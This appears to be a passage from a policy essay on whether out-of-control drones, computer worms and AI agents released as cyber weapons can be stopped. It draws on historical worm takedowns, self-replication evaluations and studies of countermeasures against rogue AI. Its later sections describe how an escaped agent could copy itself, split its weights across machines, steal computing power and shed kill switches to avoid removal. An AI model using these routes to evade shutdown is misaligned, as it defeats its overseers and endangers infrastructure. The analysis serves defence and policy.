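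The problem of shared causes does carry over. The self-destruct matters most when a drone has hit a tree, lost power and landed in a ditch with a cracked circuit board, and the same damage can stop the self-destruct from working. Tests on intact drones provide little evidence about such cases. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of drones damaged this way will stay live, the company would have to crash about 300 of them and see the self-destruct work every time. To support a claim of one in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 crashes without a failure. A buyer should ask how many of the company's test drones were already damaged, and whether it counted a drone that lay in a field with a live warhead as a failure.

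A promise of self-deactivation is easier to believe, because every battery runs down eventually. GICHD calls a short-lived battery a reliable way to deactivate sensor-guided bomblets, but adds that the bomblets are still not safe. The method works only if the fuze needs the battery. A drone with a simple mechanical impact fuze can explode even when its battery is dead. The protocol on mines also requires that the battery run down irreversibly, which rules out one that a solar panel can recharge.

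### The argument from fuel and supply

Dubber and Lazar argue that physical weapons are limited even without designed safeguards, because an out-of-control machine can do only so much damage before it needs fuel, ammunition or maintenance. They conclude that a single rogue machine is more like an industrial accident than a catastrophe. They treat nuclear and biological weapons separately, because a single one could cause a catastrophe.

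The argument holds for a single attack drone, which has one warhead, fuel for a few hours and no resupply. But armies release many drones at once, and supply limits each one separately. Norwegian People's Aid compares two versions of an American missile, one with a single warhead and one with 950 bomblets. If 10 percent of warheads fail in both, an attack with 500 missiles leaves 50 duds with the first version and 47,500 with the second. If a state launched 10,000 drones and 1 percent failed to stop, 100 would still be live. Some navies are planning for large numbers, and Klare cites analysts who think the US Navy could buy hundreds of robotic vessels for the price of one modern destroyer.

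Fuel is also a weaker limit on machines that can stay out for a long time. Sea Hunter, a 132-foot American ship with no crew, was meant to search for submarines for months at a time. By 2019 it had sailed from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back. It reports what it finds to human operators, but Klare expects that some later versions might attack by themselves. If one of those went out of control, its fuel might last well beyond a ceasefire.

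A machine that recharges could last longer still. A drone waiting beside a road might use 1 watt to run its sensors, or 24 watt-hours a day. A 10-watt solar panel would supply 30 watt-hours in three hours of full sun, so the drone could wait until water or dirt ruined one of its parts. Recharging would therefore give the drone more time to use its only warhead on the wrong vehicle.

Mines and duds are the clearest exception, because they use no fuel and need no maintenance. The United States dropped more than 260 million bomblets on Laos during the Vietnam War. The Laotian clearance programme assumes that 30 percent failed, which would have left 78 million unexploded. The International Committee of the Red Cross estimates the number at 9 to 27 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Red Cross attributes more than 10,000 civilian casualties to these unexploded bomblets.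 Some 40 years after the bombing, they were still regularly killing and injuring people.

Israel fired most of the cluster munitions it used in Lebanon during the last three days of the 34-day war, after the two sides had agreed to a UN ceasefire deal, according to the Congressional Research Service. The UN-backed clearance centre estimated that about a million of some four million bomblets failed to explode. A failure rate of 1 percent would still have left 40,000 unexploded. These bomblets were not out of control in Dubber and Lazar's sense, but people returning to their fields faced the same danger as if they had been.

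Limiting a weapon's supplies also doesn't limit how the enemy responds. Klare describes robotic vessels chasing a submarine that carries nuclear missiles. The submarine's captain might launch the missiles for fear of losing them, even if the vessels never fired a shot.

Dubber and Lazar make a stronger case when they compare machines with software. Forty live drones can make at most forty more attacks, and their owner knows that limit even if he cannot reach any of them. A hostile program has no such limit, because it can copy itself.

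## How computer worms and state cyber weapons spread and were stopped

No state is known to have released an AI agent that copies itself, so the best evidence on removing one comes from ordinary worms and other hostile programs. In the best-documented cases, people other than the makers usually did most of the removal.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the Internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his criminal appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to show weaknesses in network security. He meant the worm to spread widely while using too little computing time to be noticed.

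Morris built two limits into the worm. Each copy died when someone shut down its computer, which usually happened every week or two. The worm also checked whether a computer already had a copy, and moved on if the computer answered yes. But Morris worried that administrators would set their computers to answer yes falsely, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer.

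This protection against forgery made the limit ineffective because the worm reached the same computers far more often than Morris had expected. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reports that one machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts in one night. If all had succeeded, the one-in-seven rule would have left about 32 extra copies running on it. The paper describes the rule slightly differently, with one copy in seven never checking for others. Either way, computers across the country became overloaded and slowed down or crashed.

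When Morris realised what was happening, he phoned a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth. At 3:34 the next morning, Sudduth anonymously posted three short instructions for stopping the worm. Seeley's *Tour of the Worm* quotes his apology on Morris's behalf: "Here is the gist of a message I got; I'm sorry." The instructions were for administrators, because the worm could not receive commands. The post took more than 24 hours to spread, partly because the worm had clogged the network.

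University programmers had meanwhile worked out how to stop the worm. A group at Berkeley published the first countermeasures by 5 a.m., less than 12 hours after it appeared. These included a patch for one of the flaws the worm exploited, but that afternoon staff at Purdue University found that it was reinfecting patched machines by a second route. People at Berkeley and MIT had known about the second route for more than 12 hours but hadn't publicised it. Many sites had disconnected from the Internet to protect themselves, so they didn't receive the repairs.

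Most sites had removed the worm by Friday evening, two days after its release, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989) by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. A few copies were still trying to infect machines in early December.

Nobody knows how many computers the worm infected. The usual figure of 6,000 reportedly comes from taking an estimate that 10 percent of MIT's machines were infected and applying that rate to the whole Internet. GAO also cites a Harvard researcher who questioned users and estimated 1,000 to 3,000.

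### Stuxnet and Flame

Stuxnet was a worm that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where it sabotaged centrifuges by altering the industrial controllers that ran them. Journalists and researchers attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially acknowledged it. The computers that engineers use to program such controllers are often not connected to the Internet, so Stuxnet's makers designed it to copy itself over local networks and on USB sticks.

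Stuxnet's makers also gave it many more limits than Morris gave his worm. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis of the code by the security company Symantec, found that Stuxnet checked for one specific industrial set-up before it altered a controller. A copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three computers. Stuxnet did not install itself on computers that had a certain value stored on them, which may have been a way to exempt chosen machines. It stopped infecting computers after 24 June 2012.

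Stuxnet still spread far beyond Natanz. By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, about 60 percent of them in Iran, and had seen infections in more than 155 countries. Each copy carried a record of the computers infected before it. Symantec used these records to trace 12,000 infections to ten initial ones, at five organisations with a presence in Iran. Symantec thinks the worm escaped through other organisations that worked with those five.

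Stuxnet spread beyond Natanz despite the limits on its spread, but it did little physical damage elsewhere because it attacked only controllers that matched its target, and few outside Natanz did.

Stuxnet's makers probably could not have predicted how far it would spread. They released one version into one of their five target organisations in March 2010, and a nearly identical version into the same organisation and two others soon afterwards. But the March version caused 69 percent of the traced infections. Symantec suggests that this version may have started in a department with weaker security, but adds that the figures could be distorted because it recovered only a small share of the samples.

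Stuxnet had been spreading for about a year when a security company reported it in June 2010. On 2 August, almost seven weeks later, Microsoft patched the flaw that let it spread by USB stick. The makers had included an uninstall function, and could send new code to infected computers that contacted either of two web addresses. But somebody redirected both addresses to take away the makers' control, and Iran probably blocked connections to them in August. These steps protected the victims from new attacks, but also stopped the makers from using those addresses to order the worm to uninstall itself.

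Stuxnet's expiry date needed no communication and took effect two years after the worm's discovery. An earlier version was due to stop infecting computers on 4 July 2009, 12 days after the makers compiled its successor, so they may have used expiry dates to retire old versions. But an expiry date depends on each computer's clock and does not undo the changes the program has made. Stuxnet also hid its changes to the controllers, so an engineer who inspected one would have seen nothing wrong.

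Flame is the clearest example of a cyber weapon that its own operators recalled. It was a spying program that researchers found in May 2012 on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. Days after the discovery was made public, the operators sent infected computers a command to remove it. The Register's *Flame gets suicide command* (2012) reports that Symantec caught the command on honeypots, computers set up to attract attacks, and named it "urgent suicide". The command delivered a file that deleted a long list of files and folders and then overwrote the disk with random characters. Symantec said the aim was to "completely remove Flamer", another name for the program, according to SecurityWeek.

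Flame already had an uninstall function called SUICIDE. Its operators used a new removal program instead, and Symantec didn't know why, IT World Canada reports. The operators had finished the latest version of the removal program on 9 May, almost three weeks before the public learned of Flame, so they had apparently planned for a recall.

The command to remove Flame reached only computers that contacted servers the operators still controlled, and there is no public count of how many did. The operators probably wanted to destroy evidence, but security companies already had copies of Flame. In 2019, researchers at the security company Chronicle reported newer versions, apparently built about two years after the removal.

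### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry encrypted a computer's files and demanded a ransom. It began spreading between Windows computers on 12 May 2017, through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Within days, Europol had counted more than 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

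Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, halted most of the WannaCry outbreak within hours. He noticed that the worm tried to contact a web address that nobody owned, and registered it for about ten dollars to track the infections. He learned only afterwards that each copy shut down if the address responded. The makers never explained this kill switch. They may have wanted WannaCry to shut down on researchers' test computers, which often simulate a response from any address.

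The kill switch did not recover files that WannaCry had already encrypted. It also failed on any network where the worm could not reach the kill switch's web address. Security staff normally block addresses that hostile software contacts, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had to tell organisations to leave this one open. Other attackers flooded the address with traffic to knock it offline, which would have let the worm spread again. Within days, researchers also found altered versions that used a different address or made no check.

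On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but even its makers had no practical way to restore the files. Inside a company's network, it spread by exploiting the flaw WannaCry had used and by using passwords stolen from infected machines. Those passwords could let it spread from one unpatched computer to hundreds of patched ones. NotPetya reached other countries mainly through the networks of companies that did business in Ukraine.

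Nobody found a kill switch that would stop NotPetya everywhere. Researchers discovered that an administrator could protect a single computer by creating a certain file on it, but NotPetya did most of its damage within hours. The chairman of the shipping company Maersk later said his staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days.

The usual estimate of the total damage, 10 billion dollars, is rough. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired in 2018. The government has not published the calculation, and in its public statement that year the White House said only "billions of dollars". The total was certainly large, since American prosecutors who charged six Russian officers in 2020 put the losses of just three victims at nearly 1 billion dollars.

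### Losing a technique

WannaCry and NotPetya both used EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, whose members remain unidentified, published EternalBlue and other tools on 14 April 2017. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote after the WannaCry attack that its makers had used code stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency has not publicly confirmed this.

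The NSA could have halted all its own operations that used EternalBlue, but this would not have stopped anyone else who had downloaded it. Recalling particular copies of a program does not prevent others from using the technique behind them. The only remedy was to fix the flaw that EternalBlue exploited. Microsoft released a patch a month before the leak, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, but many organisations had still not installed it when WannaCry began to spread.

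A state can also reveal a technique to its enemies by using it. In 2019 Symantec reported that a Chinese group had used versions of NSA tools since March 2016, more than a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. The group may have observed an American attack and reconstructed the tools from the network traffic. Captured code may be almost ready to use, whereas an enemy that studies a captured drone still has to manufacture its own.

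The state with an agent in the enemy's power grid would face the same risk. If the enemy's engineers had recorded the agent's attacks during the night, they could reuse its methods even after every copy was gone.

### Removal by police and security companies

Emotet was a criminal program that spread by email and installed other criminals' software. The US Justice Department said Emotet had infected more than 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021. In January 2021, police from eight countries took over its servers. German police then used Emotet's own update system to send infected computers a file that uninstalled it on 25 April.

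The file that the police used to remove Emotet did not remove any other hostile software that Emotet had brought in. Some of the people who knew how to run Emotet were also still free, and in November 2021 criminals started rebuilding it by installing it on computers that another hostile program, TrickBot, already controlled.

PlugX is a spying program that several Chinese groups have used. One version kept spreading through USB sticks after its operators abandoned the server that controlled it. In September 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the server's address for seven dollars. Between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses contacted the server every day.

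This version of PlugX had a command for deleting itself, which Sekoia could now send. But sending it would change files on other people's computers around the world, so the company left the decision to each country's authorities. French authorities began a removal operation in July 2024. In the United States, the FBI obtained nine court warrants and checked beforehand that the command did not affect a computer's normal functions. By January 2025 it had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 American computers. The command could not reach offline computers or infected USB sticks that were not plugged in.

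Hutchins and Sekoia could intervene only because WannaCry and PlugX did not check who controlled the addresses they contacted. Conficker, a worm that infected millions of computers from late 2008, accepted only updates digitally signed by its makers. A group of companies blocked many of the web addresses Conficker used, but without the makers' key the group could not send a removal command through the worm's update system.

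When a state protects its cyber weapon with digital signatures, the enemy cannot forge a stop order, but the signatures also prevent a neutral country or security company from using the weapon's channel to help. If the government that holds the key falls, perhaps nobody will be able to stop the weapon through that channel.

### How many computers need protection

Defenders can end an outbreak without protecting every computer. If each infected machine would infect R others before someone cleans it, protecting a fraction p of the vulnerable machines reduces that number to R(1 − p). The outbreak shrinks when R(1 − p) is below 1, so p must be greater than 1 − 1/R. For R = 3, defenders must protect more than two-thirds of the vulnerable machines.

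The table shows what happens if an outbreak with R = 3 begins with ten infected machines in a very large network.

| Share of vulnerable machines protected | Others infected by each machine | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | About 580 new infections in the tenth round, and still growing |
| 70% | 0.9 | About 100 infections in all |
| 80% | 0.6 | About 25 infections in all |

R equals the number of machines that one infected machine infects per hour, multiplied by the hours before someone cleans it. It therefore depends on the defenders as well as the worm, and cleaning machines twice as quickly halves it. A fast worm can still have a very high threshold. If each infected machine infects ten others an hour for ten hours, R is 100 and defenders must protect more than 99 percent of machines.

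The formula also assumes that every machine is equally likely to infect any other, but real networks are uneven. Suppose 80 percent of machines have the patch, and the rest are all in a few companies that never installed it. The worm would still spread inside those companies as if nobody were protected. The formula is even less reliable for NotPetya, which could infect patched machines using passwords it had stolen.

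### Why old worms survive

Symantec notes that worms like Stuxnet typically keep spreading through unpatched computers. Patches take time to produce, and many owners install them late or never. More than a month after the Morris worm, several manufacturers had reportedly still not supplied patches for the flaws it used. One manufacturer told GAO that it needed about 12 patches to fix one flaw, because it sold several types of computer with several versions of the operating system. It also had to check that each patch did not introduce a new flaw. Factories and hospitals have a similar problem today with machines they are not allowed to change without the manufacturer's approval.

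Disconnecting a computer from the Internet protects it against some worms, but also cuts it off from patches, antivirus updates and orders telling a worm to stop. A worm can still reach it on a USB stick. In 2016 the operator of the Gundremmingen nuclear plant in Germany found Conficker on a plant computer that was not connected to the Internet, more than seven years after the worm first appeared. In August 2018 a version of WannaCry halted production at the Taiwanese chip maker TSMC after staff connected a new machine without first checking it for viruses.

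These leftover copies can keep a worm spreading even when most computers are protected. If R = 3 and 80 percent of computers are protected, each copy that returns from an offline machine causes an average of 2.5 infections, including the first. Each outbreak soon dies out, but one infected USB stick a week would keep starting new ones.

### What made removal possible

Defenders had several advantages in these cases, though rarely all at once.

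| Program | Fix for the way it spread | Channel that could carry a stop order | What ended most of the outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | None at first | None | University programmers, in two days |
| Stuxnet | Patches from August 2010 | Two web addresses, until others redirected them | Patches, antivirus software and the expiry date, over two years |
| Flame | None when researchers found it | Servers the operators still controlled | Partly its operators, within days of exposure |
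| WannaCry | A patch two months old | A web address nobody owned | A stranger, within hours |
| NotPetya | A patch, but stolen passwords bypassed it | None known | It ran out of computers it could reach, within hours |
| Emotet | No single patch | Servers that police took over | Police, in three months |
| PlugX | No single patch | An abandoned server address | Partly authorities in several countries, after years |

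Defenders could stop a worm fastest when they had a way to contact it, because one command or web address could stop thousands of copies at once. But this worked only for machines that were online. A patch protects machines whether or not anyone can contact the worm, but it doesn't remove existing copies. Antivirus software can find those copies by looking for a known pattern in the code, called a signature (unrelated to the digital signatures on orders). Defenders needed both patches and antivirus software, since a machine that is cleaned but not patched can be infected again.

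Antivirus patterns and removal tools worked because the programs changed little from one copy to the next. Symantec collected 3,280 distinct samples of Stuxnet, but they belonged to only three versions. Programmers at MIT finished reconstructing the Morris worm's code about 36 hours after its release, and what they learned applied to every copy. When people altered a program, as with WannaCry, defenders had to study it again. Dubber and Lazar cite AI tools that let hostile software rewrite its own code to evade antivirus patterns, so the engineers might not have 36 hours to study an agent in the enemy's grid before it changed.

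## Whether an AI agent released as a cyber weapon could be removed

A worm is small and runs on almost any computer it reaches. An AI agent that works out its own attacks needs a model many thousands of times larger than a worm, and expensive chips to run it. The agent's ability to change its methods would make it harder to remove than a worm, but its size would give engineers more to look for.

An agent that runs on its owner's computers leaves only a small program inside the enemy's power grid. Once the owner switches off the model, engineers can remove that program as they would older malware. An agent that has taken its model weights with it and can keep itself running is much harder to remove.

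### Copies and fragments

Dubber and Lazar write that an agent might start copying itself because it discovers that this helps it reach its goal, or because its designers built the ability in. It could also split its model into fragments on machines in different countries and keep several copies of each. If defenders took some of these machines offline, the others would restore the lost fragments elsewhere. Defenders would have to find every fragment among billions of vulnerable devices, and they might never be certain that they had. Dubber and Lazar think complete removal could mean rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications.

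Nobody could be certain that every copy of a released AI agent had been removed. Nobody has removed every copy of the Conficker worm either, and in practice it matters more whether the remaining pieces can still run. Splitting a model into fragments makes this less likely, because the model doesn't work if one is missing. Defenders can therefore stop it by destroying every copy of a single fragment.

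The table assumes that defenders clean machines at random. It compares a model split into 20 fragments, where each machine holds one fragment, with a model stored whole on each machine.

| What the agent has stored | Chance that a working model survives if defenders clean 90% of machines | If they clean 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 whole copies on 100 machines | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 5 copies of each fragment on 100 machines | Practically none | Practically none |
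| 50 copies of each fragment on 1,000 machines | 90% | Practically none |

Whole copies are the hardest to eliminate, but each one needs a machine powerful enough to run the entire model. The table also assumes that the agent makes no repairs during the clean-up. If it can replace fragments as quickly as defenders delete them, a slow clean-up will never end. And if its designers built it on a model that anyone can download, it can fetch the missing fragments again.

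### What an agent needs to keep running

An agent that has lost or escaped its owner has to meet five broad needs on its own, and each gives defenders an opportunity.

| Need | Why the agent has it | What defenders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Its model runs only on suitable machines | Find and seize those machines |
| Coordination | Its copies have to share work without getting in one another's way | Trace or block their messages |
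| Computing power and money | Chips and electricity cost money, unless the agent steals them | Close accounts and freeze payments |
| Avoiding shutdown | Defenders keep removing copies | Clean machines faster than it can replace them |
| Adaptation | Defences change | Change them faster than it can learn |

An owner who still supplies these things can recall the agent by withdrawing them. An agent that nobody can recall this way must meet all five needs itself, so its weakest skill limits how long it lasts.

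Early agents would probably run out of money or computing power before they did much damage. An escaped agent would also have to keep to its new purpose for months while its former owner tried to reprogram it or shut it down. If a population of agents did survive, it might remain only a nuisance, like online crime, as long as the authorities kept removing copies. The danger would be greater if agents learned to improve themselves cheaply, or if a government sheltered them in return for money or intelligence.

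The weights of a large published model take up roughly 150 to 800 gigabytes, while the main file of WannaCry took up less than 4 megabytes. At 100 megabits per second, sending 800 gigabytes takes about 18 hours, and sending WannaCry's file takes less than a third of a second. Smaller models of about 4 gigabytes will run on an ordinary computer, but they are much less capable, and many industrial control systems can't run even those.

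The first models able to run long attacks by themselves might need tens to hundreds of the best AI chips. At an assumed rent of 2 dollars an hour per chip, 100 chips would cost 144,000 dollars a month. This cost is a barrier to keeping such an agent running, but it falls with time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of two to three every year. At that rate, an equally capable agent might cost between 5,000 and 18,000 dollars a month after three years.

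Splitting a language model across distant machines would slow it down. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and if 20 machines in different countries each hold a fragment of the model, every token has to pass through all of them. At 50 milliseconds for each handover, the model writes one token a second. In a data centre, it might write 50. An attack of 1,000 steps, with 500 tokens in each step, would take almost six days instead of less than three hours.

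Dubber and Lazar accept that slow connections limit how responsive and stealthy such an agent could be, but they call these "engineering hurdles" and expect a well-funded state to overcome them within a few years. Slowness matters little while the agent waits for months inside a network, but it becomes a serious weakness once engineers have found the agent, because they can change passwords and disconnect machines while it is still working out its next step.

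### Fragility, size and a ban

Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that an autonomous agent would break down without human help. They reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, because traffic follows fixed rules and carries labels. WannaCry and NotPetya could not adapt at all, yet they did more than $14 billion of damage by Dubber and Lazar's figure.

The two worms show that a crude program can do enormous harm, but they are weaker evidence of whether an agent would survive, because they needed no judgement. An agent has to decide which of its findings are true, and it can't learn from labels on network traffic whether a server matters or whether an engineer has set a trap. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the agent did most of the work, but *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy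 and Strategy, notes that the agent sometimes overstated its findings or fabricated data. Humans still reviewed its results and approved further actions, and it relied on existing weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. An agent with no one to correct it might waste weeks on an invented password, but its unreliability doesn't make it safe, because it might also mistake a hospital's network for the army's.

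Dubber and Lazar argue that an AI agent's large size would not necessarily get it noticed, since thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from companies, including the American health insurer Anthem and the telephone company AT&T, without timely detection. They add that an agent could install its whole model on only a few powerful machines that nobody watches closely, and put tiny programs on the rest.

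The thefts are good evidence that an agent could move its weights unnoticed, but weaker evidence that it could keep using them. A thief has to avoid detection only until the transfer ends, whereas a running model uses chips and electricity every day, and whoever pays for them may eventually question the cost. An inactive copy avoids this problem and could stay hidden for years, but it does no harm until it starts running, which makes it easier to find.

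The third objection is that governments could ban such agents. Dubber and Lazar answer that cyber weapons are cheap and easy to deny, and that a state can't show inspectors the flaws its weapon exploits without making those flaws useless. Code also spreads more easily than nuclear material. They fear that a ban wouldn't stop rogue states and criminals and would make defenders complacent.

Their reply is convincing against a ban as a complete solution, but less so against a ban as one measure among several. Dubber and Lazar themselves want governments to stop giving such agents to proxy groups, and they want researchers to think twice before publishing models. Both proposals depend on restraint that outsiders would find hard to verify. The complacency they fear is possible, but they give no evidence that arms control has had this effect on cyber defence.

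### When patches stop working

Defenders can stop a worm from spreading by protecting enough machines, because most worms exploit a few known flaws. But an agent that finds new flaws can get into machines that have every available patch.

Suppose each infected machine would infect three others if nobody had any protection, and patches block only 60 percent of the agent's methods. If every machine had every patch, each infected machine would still infect an average of 1.2 others, so the outbreak would grow. Defenders would also have to clean machines faster. Cleaning them twice as quickly would reduce the average to 0.6, and the outbreak would die out.

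An agent that finds a new software flaw still needs machines powerful enough to run its model. If only one machine in 50 can run it, an infected machine that spreads to three others at random creates 0.06 new full copies on average. The agent would therefore have to seek out data centres and other powerful machines. Defenders should concentrate on protecting those, since the tiny programs on weaker machines lose much of their ability when no full copy is left to direct them.

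Defenders can use the same AI tools to find flaws and fix them first. But finding a flaw is faster than testing a patch on every type of power-plant controller and waiting for a safe time to install it. Small utilities, which often lack security staff, are likely to fall furthest behind.

### What the tests have measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests whether models have the separate skills they would need to copy themselves. In *RepliBench* (2025), Black and colleagues tested models on 20 groups of tasks, including renting computers, copying weights and setting up a new agent. With ten attempts at each task, the best model succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the 20 groups. Models had trouble passing identity checks and building copies that would keep running.

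The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that success rates on its replication tasks rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to more than 60 percent for two models in 2025. The Institute had seen no model try to copy itself without instructions, and it thought a real-world attempt was unlikely to succeed. Passing most of these tests separately is much easier than passing all of them in sequence. If an agent had to complete ten stages with a 60 percent chance at each, it would finish all ten about 0.6 percent of the time, although it could improve those odds by retrying stages where failure did not expose it.

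The Institute also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. One represents a company's network, and an attacker needs 32 steps to take it over. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), the Institute's researchers tested several models on this range with the same computing budget. A model from August 2024 completed an average of 1.7 steps, and one from February 2026 completed 9.8. In April 2026 the Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

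A second range simulates an industrial control system and more closely resembles the power grid in the example. The newest models in the study completed an average of fewer than two of its seven steps, though models are improving so quickly that this figure is probably out of date. Neither range had active defenders or penalized the model for setting off alarms, so the results measure how well an agent can break in but provide little evidence of how long it could stay.

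Forecasts that agents will be able to run whole campaigns by 2028 to 2030 are based on another measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled human would take. The forecasts use one working month, or 192 hours, as a rough minimum for a campaign against a well-defended network, and assume that the time horizon doubles every seven or eight months. Several later measurements suggest that it doubles about every four months.

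| Starting point | Doublings needed to reach 192 hours | Date at the older pace | Date if it doubles every four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks: 6 hours 34 minutes in December 2025 | 4.9 | Late 2028 | Summer 2027 |
| Cyber tasks: 1 hour 20 minutes in mid-2025 | 7.2 | Spring 2030 | Late 2027 |

METR, a research group that measures AI models' time horizons, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that these had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's measure, which requires models to succeed 80 percent of the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. At the older pace, models would have reached about 9 hours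 by then. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons longer than 16 hours.

The forecast of 2028 to 2030 therefore looks too late for the skills these tests measure, but it may still be right for a self-sustaining agent. A model that succeeds half the time would often make a mistake that exposes it. Requiring 80 percent reliability cuts the starting time horizon for software tasks from 6 hours 34 minutes to 55 minutes, which moves the date to mid-2028 even at the faster pace. If a campaign needed six months of work rather than one, the date would be another ten months later. Time horizons also do not measure whether an agent can pay its bills or stay hidden from people looking for it.

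### Kill switches and who else could use them

The owner could have every copy check regularly for an order to stop, or delete itself if it detects that someone has altered it. These features are usually part of the software around the model, so anyone with the weights can run the model in different software without these features. An agent that rebuilt its own software could also leave them out, deliberately or by mistake.

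Designers could instead train the model to shut down when it reads a secret phrase. The phrase would work on every copy, even in different software. But training can't guarantee that a model will always respond, and an enemy that learned the phrase could disable the weapon. A model could check a digital signature before obeying, but it would need a software tool for this, which a copy might lack.

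In 2023 somebody used a kill switch against Mozi, a large network of hijacked routers and other household devices. The security company ESET found that the command carried the right digital signature, so the sender had the makers' secret key. ESET suggested that the sender was either the makers or the Chinese police, perhaps with the makers' cooperation. If a government held such a key to a military agent, a spy or an occupying army could take it. If the key also authorised new instructions, whoever took it could turn the agent against that government.

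### Cutting off computing power and money

Companies that rent out computing power can close an account as soon as they connect it with an attack. Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can freeze money. Identity checks make it harder for an agent to open accounts without human help, and the failures in *RepliBench* suggest that these checks were a real obstacle in 2025. They will probably become less effective as AI-generated documents and video improve.

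These measures work best on an agent that pays for its computers. One that steals computing power has no account of its own to close, so the owner of each machine has to notice the theft. Copies may also be running in countries that don't cooperate. In the example, the two governments have just agreed to a ceasefire and might help each other, but an ally of either side could keep a captured copy for study.

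### Disconnecting the Internet and other extreme measures

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND Corporation study, examines what the United States could do quickly and alone against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. It covers ways to shut down the Internet, nuclear explosions in space, and software that hunts the AI. A nuclear explosion in space would send out an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can damage electronics far below.

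| Measure | What it would take | Likely effect on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the routes that direct Internet traffic | Control of nearly all the largest network companies, many of them outside the United States | Contains it, unless it sets up other routes |
| Shutting down the root servers behind Internet names | Control of 12 operators, nine of them American | Most lookups fail after about a day, but the AI can use numerical addresses |
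| Cutting exchange points and undersea cables | Attacks on the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and key groups of cables, to disrupt most traffic | Slows it |
| Electromagnetic pulses | About 150 nuclear explosions to cover a tenth of the world's land | Highly uncertain, because buildings weaken the pulse |

Shutting down the Internet would disrupt banks, emergency services and the control of power and water. It would not delete any copies of the agent, and engineers would have to find those that remained without using the Internet to coordinate. Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions could destroy power grids across whole continents, and other nuclear powers might take the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer judges that using such pulses may not be a viable option.

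He says less about a more limited military agent, which might depend on Internet names or on one group of servers. He also leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre or separating one network from the rest, although he thinks they are likely to be critical. These are the obvious measures against an agent in one country's power grid. An operator can disconnect the control network from the office network and the Internet within minutes, if someone has prepared for it. Dubber and Lazar want infrastructure companies to divide their networks in advance, so that an agent that reaches a water plant can't move on to the power supply.

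Vermeer considers AI tools relatively more promising, but highly speculative. What he calls "digital vermin" would multiply on the machines the rogue AI needs and use up their computing power. A "hunter/killer AI" would break into infected machines and delete the rogue. A government could run the hunter in its own data centres, while the rogue would have only the computing power it could steal. Restricting the hunter to keep it under control could make it lose to the rogue, but without those restrictions it might become a second agent that has to be removed. A kill switch in the vermin would help people clean up afterwards, but the rogue might find and trigger it first.

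There is a precedent for releasing one program to remove another, though with software much simpler than an AI agent. In August 2003, somebody released Welchia, a worm that removed another worm, Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw that both used. Welchia generated so much traffic searching for new machines that it disrupted networks, including the US Navy's. It was due to delete itself in 2004.

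Dubber and Lazar suggest two less aggressive methods. Defenders could feed an agent corrupted data to make it erratic, or set up decoy computers that lure it into leaving fragments of its model for engineers to study. Each fragment could help them recognise the others. Corrupted data is riskier inside a working power grid, where an erratic agent might do more damage than a methodical one.

### Running the grid by hand

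Defenders can also limit the harm an agent does before they have removed it. Dubber and Lazar recommend that power and water companies remain able to operate their equipment by hand on site, keep paper copies of critical records, and have a way to communicate without the affected networks.

Ukraine has shown that power companies can fall back on manual operation after a cyberattack. In December 2015, Russian hackers opened circuit breakers at three regional power companies and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. The companies restored it within hours by sending crews to the substations to close the breakers by hand. They then ran parts of the grid manually for months because the hackers had damaged the control systems. A company that has automated its substations and dismissed those crews couldn't do the same. Dubber and Lazar note that operators often neglect such backups because of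 their cost.

In the example, the enemy could keep its hospitals supplied by running the grid manually while its engineers replaced every suspect machine. The engineers could then declare the grid clean with reasonable confidence, even if copies of the agent survived on computers elsewhere. The owner could shorten the work by handing over the agent's logs, its design and a list of the machines it had reached. The owner would also have to convince the enemy that any later attack was not deliberate.

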